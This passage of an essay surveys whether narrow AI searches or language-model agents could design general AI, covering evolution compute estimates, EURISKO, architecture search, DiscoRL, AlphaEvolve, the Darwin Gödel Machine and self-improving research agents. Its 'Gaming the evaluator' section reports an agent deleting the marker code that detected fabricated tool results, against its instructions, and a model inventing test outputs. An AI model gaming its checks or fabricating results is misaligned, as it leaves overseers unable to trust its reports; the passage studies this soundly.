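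This limits how many hard steps there were but gives almost no information about how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson gave the example of people who have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred will take about the same time, because anyone who took longer failed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the same would be true of a lock with an expected time of a million years. They infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But even one step, if it were hard enough, would make a rerun of evolution fail.

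Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps at all. They examine the five most popular candidates, which are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists regard these as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations:

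- Other lineages may have made the same step and died out without trace. Plants and algae descend from an ancient merger between a cell and a photosynthetic bacterium, which biologists long thought unique. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and vanished a billion years earlier nobody would have recognised them.
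- The first lineage to succeed may have taken the available food and space, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could follow.

Mills and colleagues also explain, without appealing to luck, why humans appeared late in Earth's history. Humans need an atmosphere with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that much only for about the last 9% of its history. On this account, humans appeared late because the planet took that long to become habitable for them. Mills and colleagues present their model as a testable alternative to the older one, not as a refutation of it.

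Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends hard steps but accepts much of the geology. He adds waiting periods to the formula, during which the next step cannot happen because the planet is still changing. With 1.5 billion years of these delays, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. His candidates are photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans. Telescopes may help settle the dispute. Watson predicts that almost no other planets will have oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life, but if there were no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on planets where life has lasted a long time.

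Most of the dispute doesn't matter for AI, because engineers have electricity and don't need to invent photosynthesis or the complex cell, however improbable those were. Only the last item on Watson's list concerns the design of minds. Mills and colleagues doubt that this step was hard, because tool use, problem-solving and social learning all occur in other animals. They also suggest that other human-like species may have evolved and then lost out to ours. That is plausible, but we have no second example of a technological species, so nobody can rule out that the last step took luck.

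### What a rerun would cost

Suppose that evolution was not especially lucky. The next thing to estimate is how much computation it took. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate, in a report on when AI might transform the economy. It counts FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and adds up what all animal nervous systems did between the first neurons and modern humans:

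- The average ancestor was tiny, so Cotra takes the nematode, a small worm, as typical. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time.
- Each nervous system did about 10⁴ FLOP per second. One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses.
- Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds.

Multiplying these gives 10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP. 600 million years is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here because estimates of the nematode population alone range from 10²⁰ to 10²².

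Shulman and Bostrom had instead counted neurons, assuming 10²⁵ in the world at any time over a billion years of evolution. They calculated that repeating this in one year would require a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron requires. (Multiplying their inputs gives 10³⁴ at the low end, not 10³¹.) The top of the range comes to about 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the year, about thirty billion times Cotra's figure.

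In mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI listed xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's estimate is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. Epoch AI also found that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. If that fivefold growth continued, training runs would reach Cotra's estimate about 20 years after Grok 4's release in 2025 (log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20).

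| What the search would need | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Years at fivefold growth (sixfold to fourfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 (18 to 24) |
| The same, if only one rerun in 1,000 succeeds | 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 25 (22 to 29) |
| The same, with a search 100,000 times as efficient | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10⁹ | 13 (12 to 15) |
| The same, with a search ten billion times as efficient | 10³¹ | 20,000 | 6 (6 to 7) |
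| Top of Shulman and Bostrom's range | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 35 (32 to 41) |

The growth is unlikely to last twenty years, because it comes partly from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, with no increase in spending, closing the same gap would take about 96 years. Even an undisclosed training run ten times as large as Grok 4's would shorten the wait by less than a year and a half at fivefold annual growth.

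Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate, that site would need nearly two trillion years to do 10⁴¹ FLOP. A straightforward rerun of evolution is therefore out of the question for now, and a narrow AI that designed minds this way would be useless.

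### Why a directed search could be cheaper

A designer would not have to search as wastefully as evolution did. Cotra gave only a 10% probability to the hypothesis that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take about as much computation as evolution, and a combined 80% to the hypotheses that it would take less. A designer could save computation in at least three places.

Builders can choose what to select for. Natural selection favored animals that left more offspring, and intelligence often reduces an animal's chances of having them, because big brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Much of the selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Survival also depended partly on luck, so animals with better brains often died before passing them on. Builders could test candidates directly on reasoning, with problems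 that get harder in small steps. They could also keep far fewer candidates than nature did, since the number of worms, for example, depends on the food supply rather than on how many an efficient search would need.

Gradients also save work. An animal's success or failure provides roughly one score for its whole design, with no indication of which part to change. Engineers training a neural network can calculate how a small change to each setting would affect the error, and then adjust all the settings at once. For a network with a billion settings, this takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, whereas testing the settings one by one would take a billion runs. Cotra points to AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned the strategy game StarCraft with about 10²³ FLOP. Animal brains did more than that in a single second of evolutionary history. If the same amount of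 computation produced the same ability in both cases, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

Gradients offer this advantage only for settings that can change smoothly. Many choices in AI design, such as which learning procedure to use, can't be varied that way, so a narrow designer has to go back to proposing and testing candidates, although it can train each one with gradients.

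A search can also start from designs that already work. Cotra's evolution estimate includes the whole route from a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells, but no engineer would repeat that route. Running the brain that evolution found takes much less computation than finding it did. Cotra estimates that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and the age of 32. That is 1/500 of the computation used to train Grok 4 and 1/10¹⁷ of the computation used by evolution.

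No one knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The last of these would reduce Cotra's total to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can do in about ten seconds. This range is too wide for anyone to predict from the evolution estimate how much computation designing a general AI will take. The estimate is more useful as a rough upper limit, but only if evolution was not lucky and the estimate leaves out nothing important.

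### The cost of a world to live in

Cotra's total covers only nervous systems, but a rerun of evolution on a computer would also have to simulate some substitute for the bodies, food, weather and other animals that the real world supplied. If the simulated world took a thousand times as much computation as the brains in it, the total would rise to about 10⁴⁴ FLOP, which adds a little over four years at fivefold annual growth. A world accurate down to its atoms would take an infeasible amount of computation. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to evolve in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years.

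Cotra, Shulman and Bostrom all expect the problem to be manageable. Cotra thinks running an environment will usually take much less computation than running the AI inside it. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence, and suggest that an artificial setting built to reward abstract reasoning could work better with less computation. AI programs already learn in games and in worlds made of mathematical symbols, which take little computation to simulate.

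But the environment also tests the candidates, so a simpler environment leaves more abilities untested. Natural selection could produce general ability without anyone specifying it because animals kept facing problems that nobody had chosen. A narrow AI designer with limited compute needs an environment that is simple enough to run millions of times but varied enough to favor general ability, and evolution doesn't show us how to build one.

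## Programs that search for learning algorithms

Since the 1970s, programmers have built search loops that only look for better AI programs. These loops have no broad intelligence, so they are the clearest test of whether a narrow AI can design a general one.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began with AM, the Automated Mathematician, which appeared in 1976. AM started with a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some steered it toward promising topics and experiments, and others scored its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness". Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

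Lenat built a successor, EURISKO, to remove this limit. It treated heuristics as another subject to explore, so it could revise its own. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own* describes each EURISKO concept as a box with slots. The box for an energy gun, for example, had one slot for the type of weapon and another that pointed to data on its range. Heuristics were boxes too, so a heuristic that edited slots could edit other heuristics. EURISKO also gave each concept a numerical worth and spent more effort on those with high worth.

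Lenat tried EURISKO in eight fields, including number theory and Lisp programming. LessWrong's article on EURISKO lists chip design and the game Traveller among the program's successes. Traveller players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget, and in 1981 Lenat won a national tournament with a fleet that EURISKO had helped design. But he had weeded out the bad ideas from its results each morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

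EURISKO stalled for several reasons. Lenat and Brown concluded that AM had owed much of its success to Lisp. AM made small changes to pieces of Lisp code that defined mathematical concepts, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a good definition often gave another good one. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always made it useless. So Lenat himself had to design a new language for heuristics in which small changes usually made sense, a property Ashby called continuity.

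The evaluator was also weak. One heuristic reached nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever EURISKO found something valuable. Lenat also had to write in a great deal of knowledge by hand for each new field, which frustrated him so much that he turned to Cyc, a project to record everyday knowledge for computers. He never released EURISKO's code, so for decades outsiders could not check how much the program had done by itself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer using the name White_Flame describes finding the code in a public archive after Lenat's death in 2023.

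### Searching for network designs

Later searches varied the design of neural networks, which then learned their task through training. The best-known early example is *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google. They gave a small network, the controller, a set of options for each layer of an image-recognition network. The controller proposed a complete design, the system trained a network with that design, and the network's accuracy on images outside the training set became the controller's reward. Over time the controller proposed more designs like the successful ones.

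The search trained 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics chips at once. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the best design from one version of the search misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then reduced the error to 3.65% by adding more filters. They had also set the schedule for making the networks deeper, and they tuned the winning design's training settings afterwards.

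It was hard to tell from such results how much the controller had contributed. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, checked by taking it out. They picked designs at random, stopped training the unpromising ones early and kept the best. On CIFAR-10, this gave an error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On a language task, it reached a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3 for ENAS. (A perplexity of 56 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had 56 equally likely words to choose from.)

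A newer method, DARTS, still beat this simple version of random search. Li and Talwalkar then let all the random designs share one set of trained weights, so testing each design took far less computation. With that change, random search achieved the best published result of any architecture search on the language task and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10.

Random search did so well because people had filled the search space with good designs. When DARTS designed a network for the language task, it chose only the wiring of a small cell with eight nodes and one of four functions for each node. People had chosen the functions, the training method and the way to build cells into a network. In the evaluator calculation, these choices raised the chance that any one proposal was good. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends a random baseline to show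 whether good results come from the space or the search method.

Random search is still a strong baseline, according to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026). But the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) cites studies in which it does badly in large, varied search spaces. A search method can contribute more when people have built less of their own knowledge into the search space.

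### Starting from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, took out as much of the human design as they could. Their search could use 65 operations, nearly all of them things that people learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a number by a vector. They left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. Each candidate was a program in three parts: Setup prepares the memory, Predict gives an answer for an example, and Learn changes the memory after the program receives the right answer. The search ran as follows:

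1. Start with a population of 100 to 1,000 programs, all empty.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
3. Usually, change the copy at random. The change may add or delete an instruction, replace all the instructions in one of the three parts, or alter one detail of an instruction, such as where it stores its result.
4. Score the copy. Run Setup once, then run Predict and Learn on each training example, then run Predict alone on new examples. The score is the median accuracy over several tasks.
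5. Add the copy to the population, delete the oldest program and go back to step 2.

Good programs are rare in this space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10⁷ outperformed a hand-written one, and for some other simple tasks the figure was one in 10¹². Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on the first task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

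Because good programs are rare, Real and colleagues made the tests take very little computing time. They shrank each image to between 8 and 256 numbers, dropped weak programs early and skipped any program that behaved just like an earlier one. One processor core could then get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. Their main search ran on 10,000 cores for five days, which at that rate comes to between 9 × 10¹² and 4 × 10¹³ programs.

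One experiment shows how much the search's result depends on the evaluator. The programs had to imitate a small "teacher" neural network with random settings. When the evaluator scored programs on a single teacher, the search found one with that teacher's settings written in as constants, which was useless for imitating any other. With 100 different teachers, no fixed constants would work, so a program had to learn the settings for each task. The search produced one that did this by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a neural network. The proposer was equally simple in both cases.

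Real and colleagues had made the search easier in this experiment by fixing the length of each part of the program and allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs. They dropped both restrictions for the main search, which started from empty programs and used tasks such as telling two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best program scored 84.06% on full-size images, against 82.22% for the two-layer network, and it also scored higher on three other image collections.

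This program calculated gradients correctly and used several tricks that human researchers already knew, such as adding noise to its input. In other runs, the search adapted programs to their conditions. When Real and colleagues allowed little time for training, all 30 runs produced programs that took smaller learning steps as they went on, a technique human researchers commonly use. With more time, only 3 of 30 did.

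AutoML-Zero's programs performed far worse than the image-recognition systems of the day. They had no loops, so the search had to discover every layer of a network separately, and they could not express convolution, the operation behind most image recognition at the time. People also had to help the programs transfer to new tasks. For example, an evolved program might set its learning rate to a product that happened to have a good value on the search tasks, and a person had to find that line and replace it with a tunable number. Searches with more human ideas built in had been easy to beat by picking programs at random, while AutoML-Zero needed trillions of tests to match a simple network.

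### Algorithms that generate AI

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, proposed joining such searches into one system that would produce general AI. He argued that in machine learning, learned parts keep replacing hand-made ones. In computer vision, for example, researchers first programmed everything, then programmed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 let networks learn the whole system. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the making of AI too. The alternative is for people to discover perhaps hundreds of building blocks and then work out how to combine them. He thought the automated route somewhat more likely to produce general AI first, but was very unsure.

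An AI-generating algorithm, as he called it, would do three things:

- search for the network's architecture;
- search for the algorithm by which the network learns;
- generate the environments in which it learns, in an order that suits its current ability.

Architecture search is the oldest of these lines of work. When Clune wrote, it had produced the best published network on ImageNet, a much larger image collection than CIFAR-10. But human researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

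Clune considered environments the hardest part and the least studied. He noted that a program can get very good at Go by playing itself, but that this will not teach it to drive or write poetry. Engineers also cannot simply reward environments that produce more intelligent learners, because even a good measure of general intelligence would give no useful signal early in the search. Clune borrowed an example from the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagined breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests, on which they would all score zero. A measure can also reward designs that improve for a while and then stop improving. The evaluator for generality therefore has to both recognise a general AI at the end and tell which of two very limited systems is closer to becoming one.

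POET, an early system by Clune and colleagues, generated obstacle courses and trained simulated walkers on them. *DiscoGen* (2026) generated tasks for algorithm discovery. In one example, a system must improve a learning algorithm using two Atari games, but the final score also depends on games it has not seen, which makes it harder to score well by fitting the known games. However, POET's courses all test walking, and an Atari score is weak evidence of ability in most other cognitive work.

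### A machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The search for learning algorithms has gone furthest in reinforcement learning, where a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. An update rule determines how the agent's network changes after each stretch of experience. Researchers had worked out such rules by hand over many years. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) tried to discover an entire rule automatically. The rule, learned from simple tasks such as grid worlds, could then train agents on Atari games. *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a larger system from Google DeepMind, was the first to match or beat the best hand-made rules on several major benchmarks.

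Oh and colleagues made the learning rule a neural network, called the meta-network, so that they could train it with gradients instead of mutating it and testing the result. The meta-network reads an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs the probabilities with which the agent should have chosen each action and the values its predictions should have had. The agent adjusts its network toward these targets. Some predictions have a meaning that people chose, such as how much reward an action will bring. Others start with no meaning, so the meta-network can learn what is useful to predict.

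Discovery works like this:

1. Give the meta-network random settings, so that at first it teaches at random.
2. Start a large population of agents, each in its own game, all learning from the same meta-network.
3. Let each agent play and make several updates toward its targets.
4. Measure how well the updated agents play, and calculate how each setting of the meta-network affected the result. This is the meta-gradient.
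5. Adjust the meta-network to make the agents' rewards higher, and repeat. Replace each agent with a fresh one at the end of its lifetime, so that the rule keeps practising on beginners.

Let θ be an agent's settings and η the meta-network's. Each update turns θ into θ′ = Φ(θ, η, x), where x is the agent's latest experience. After T updates, the agent's performance is V(θ_T), and the meta-gradient is dV/dη. Calculating it requires working backwards through all T updates, each of which already involved a gradient. The memory needed grows with T, so engineers often have to use small networks and look only a few updates ahead. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reordered the calculation and cut the memory for intermediate results by up to 95%. DiscoRL used this technique.

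Oh and colleagues discovered a first version, Disco57, on the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. They then froze it and used it to train new agents on two sets of games it had never seen: ProcGen, whose levels a program generates, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional worlds. For the second version, Disco103, they added those games to the training set. Then they tried both versions on three further games:

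| Version | Games used for discovery | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | Atari (57 games) | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 (103 games) | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

The discovered rule had the best results on Atari and ProcGen, ahead of PPO, a widely used hand-made rule. It also did well on games with images and controls quite unlike any it had trained on, and for agents with much larger networks than those used in training. It improved as Oh and colleagues trained it on more games and more varied ones. Some of the predictions that had no meaning at first came to indicate large rewards ahead, or how varied the agent's choices would soon become.

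The search that produced Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. At full rated speed, those cores would have done about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. So searching for one component is practical, even though testing each candidate rule involves training agents.

DiscoRL is strong evidence that a narrow system can do part of an AI researcher's job better than people have. Its meta-network can only produce targets for learners, yet the rule it encodes outperformed rules that experts had refined for years. But people chose the 103 games, all of which came with a score, designed the agents' networks, and chose the rule's inputs and outputs.

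### Tests and successors in 2026

Since DeepMind released Disco103, other researchers have tested it in new conditions. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined its internal memory, which carries information from one update to the next. Luo used a simple game of catching a falling object and multiplied the rewards by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. Disco103 learned well across the whole range, but when Luo kept resetting its memory, it did so only at factors of one or more. So the search had found a way to handle rewards on very different scales.

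Luo also found that differences in stored experience can skew comparisons between algorithms. When the controls of the catching game were suddenly reversed, Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN, a well-known hand-made algorithm from DeepMind, but the two stored different amounts of past experience. With equal storage, DQN recovered slightly better. The order varied on other tasks, with Disco103 ahead in a version of the catching game that never restarts and DQN ahead in a tracking task.

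Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the Disco103 rule on a kind of problem absent from its training, learning alongside a partner that is also learning. The rule carried over, but unevenly. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In short runs of a navigation task, however, the agent using Disco103 got slightly worse, and its team improved only because of its partner.

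In *GREMLIN*, the independent researcher Octave Gaspard (2026) replaced the human-made games with random neural networks. In each game, one network determines what happens after an action. Half the reward depends on matching a hidden random strategy, and the other half is a random score for the resulting situation. Such games take almost no computation to make or run. Gaspard kept only those in which a standard learner could beat simple patterns of action, and trained a new learning rule on 16 of them with DiscoRL's method.

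On all 26 games in the tests, the new rule taught agents better than it had before training. Six of these were human-made games, where Gaspard compared it with Disco103 and DQN (average scores of five agents, higher is better):

| Game | Rule before training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
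| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN lost to DQN on all six, and even Disco103 lost on four. The test was hard for Disco103 because the agents were small, read the games' memory instead of the screen and had only 4 million steps to learn, while the shortest lifetimes in Disco103's training were 20 million steps. GREMLIN had far less training than Disco103, so it may improve with more. The games it trained on may also be too similar. They last only 128 steps and give a reward at every step, whereas in Acrobot an agent has to build up momentum for a long time before it sees any benefit. Environments that take little compute can teach something useful about learning, but Gaspard's random ones have not yet replaced games that people made.

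In other recent searches, including *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes the changes to the rule, which makes the designer far less narrow.

The narrow searches have produced good components: network layouts, a small image classifier and a learning rule that beat the best hand-made ones on major benchmarks. None has produced a general AI, or a system whose abilities steadily broaden without people widening its tests. An agent that Disco103 has trained on Seaquest cannot play Qbert, so someone has to start a new agent for that game.

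## Language models that rewrite AI systems

A random change to a program usually breaks it, which is one reason AutoML-Zero had to test trillions of programs to match a simple neural network. A language model trained on large amounts of code proposes much better changes. Most of the changed programs run, and many of the changes have a purpose a programmer would recognise. In the earlier evaluator calculation, this raises the chance that a proposal is good, so a search loop can work on long, complicated programs with far fewer tries. Language models also have much wider abilities than the earlier searches, so experiments with them are better evidence about sub-human designers than about narrow ones.

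### The loop and what it can improve

A language model by itself only produces text. To work on software it needs a scaffold, a surrounding program that gives it instructions and tools and runs the code it writes. The model and its scaffold together make up an agent. Most experiments in which agents rewrite AI systems use some version of this loop:

1. The language model reads a program and its past results, and proposes a change to the code.
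2. The loop runs the changed program on a set of tasks.
3. An evaluator, usually an automatic test, scores the result.
4. The loop stores the program and its score in an archive, unless the program is broken.
5. The loop picks a program from the archive as the parent of the next version, and the cycle starts again.

A loop that always picked the top scorer as the parent could spend all its time on small changes to one design. It could instead pick parents at random, weighting each program by its score divided by one more than its number of children. A program that scores 40% and has three children would get a weight of 10. One that scores 20% and has none would get 20, so the loop would be twice as likely to pick the weaker but less explored program.

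Such a loop can improve a tool while the language model stays fixed, for example by giving the model a better way to edit files. It can also improve a model by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Or it can produce a system that is better at making improvements than its predecessor. Recursive self-improvement needs this last result, which does not follow from the other two. Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler, for instance, got faster without getting better at optimising.

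### Faster training code at Google

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator. The system then compiles and scores the programs the models propose, and adds only the best correct ones to its archive. To keep the archive varied, it can evolve several separate populations or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

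Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on. Training involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and the chips do this faster if the software cuts the tables into pieces of a suitable size. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for cutting them, which made one important operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. A language model had helped to speed up the training of its successors, but this did not make them more capable.

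This job suited a search loop well because a program can time the new code and check that it still gives the right answers. Other problems take more preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, found that the experts using it spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the automated search produced valid solutions.

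### An agent that edits its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. In practice, most changes to an AI system can't be proven to help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues including Clune, who had proposed AI-generating algorithms, replaced the proof with a test of whether the rewrite helps.

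The experiment started with a single agent built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. In each of 80 rounds, a parent agent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. Each new agent then attempted ten programming tasks to check that it could still edit code, and attempted more if it passed. The archive kept every agent that could still edit code, including those that scored worse than their parents.

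Zhang and colleagues used two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot asks it to write solutions in several programming languages. They ran a separate search on each, and then tried the best agents with other language models and on the other set of tasks:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
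| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini swapped in | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped in | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent found on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent found on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The new features were ordinary good engineering. The agent became able to view a file by line numbers and to replace one piece of text at a time. It also began to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. These features help with most programming, which explains why they carried over to other models and tasks. The weakest result is in the last row, where an agent that had more than doubled its Polyglot score gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

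Scores measured during the search were too high. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% of the full set. With only 50 tasks, a score typically varies by six or seven points by chance, and picking the highest of many scores tends to pick one that chance has raised.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. When the first agent made all the changes and improved agents never took over, scores rose early and then levelled off. When the search had no archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. In the full search, two agents in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents before scores recovered.

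One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced an agent that matched the best human-designed open-source agent but not the best private ones. The language model stayed frozen, which limits the gains from better tools. The agents also could not change how the loop picked parents or managed the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the procedure for modifying agents editable.

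### Gaming the evaluator

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given a very long text, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one case its output showed six tests passing when it had run none. To detect this, they had the scaffold insert special markers whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was making up results.

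The loop ran for 150 rounds, with a top score of 2. One agent reached 1.67 without gaming the score, through changes such as removing invented results from its output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions told it to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could not catch them without the markers. The experimenters had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the agents could see it.

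Specification gaming is older than language models. EURISKO had a rule that got credit for other rules' discoveries. But a language model can find loopholes that random changes would rarely hit. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to cut the time needed to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both in speed and in exploiting gaps in the rules.

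A loop can also exploit its evaluator without cheating. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a short loop in which agents adjust the training code of a small language model. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the changes that worked were small adjustments to constants and even changes of the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. A lucky seed improves only the run that uses it. If the final error varies between runs that differ only in their seed, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best of 100 seeds will look about 0.0025 better than average. A loop that doesn't repeat its tests with fresh seeds will record that difference as progress.

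Even an evaluator that nobody games eventually stops being useful. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. A team from Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs has developed a method to overcome this limit. An evaluator for general ability would need a similar method.

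### An agent that rewrites a research agent

Weco, a company founded in 2023, makes AIDE, an agent that does machine-learning engineering. AIDE writes many candidate programs, runs them, and bases new ones on the most promising. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites the agent itself. According to the industry directory AI Engineer, the outer loop compares versions of the agent under fixed evaluation budgets, so a version cannot win simply by running more tests.

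After eight days without human help, Weco's rewritten agent outperformed a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand for two years. Weco published the result on 14 July 2026 and called it the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works (Noqta, *AIDE²*, 2026). The outer loop tested its changes on separate benchmarks and kept those that scored better (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026).

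AIDE² comes closer to recursion than the work on Gemini's training code, because it improves an agent that itself improves programs. But beating a hand-tuned scaffold only shows that the loop built a better research agent. There would be stronger evidence of recursion if the new agent took over the outer loop and made larger gains in the next eight days than were made in the first eight.

### Changing the model itself

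The agents in the systems above changed code but did not change the language model's abilities. In November 2026, four researchers at MIT, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, had one language model edit another's weights directly. According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a programming environment in which it could read and change the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba. Astra could also run Qwen on practice problems, for up to 50 rounds. Astra used no gradients or training.

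On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen repeated itself so much that 93% of its answers reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens (pieces of words). Astra traced the repetition to a pattern produced by two of the model's layers, and weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 of about 800 million weights. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

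| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct answers | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500, answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |

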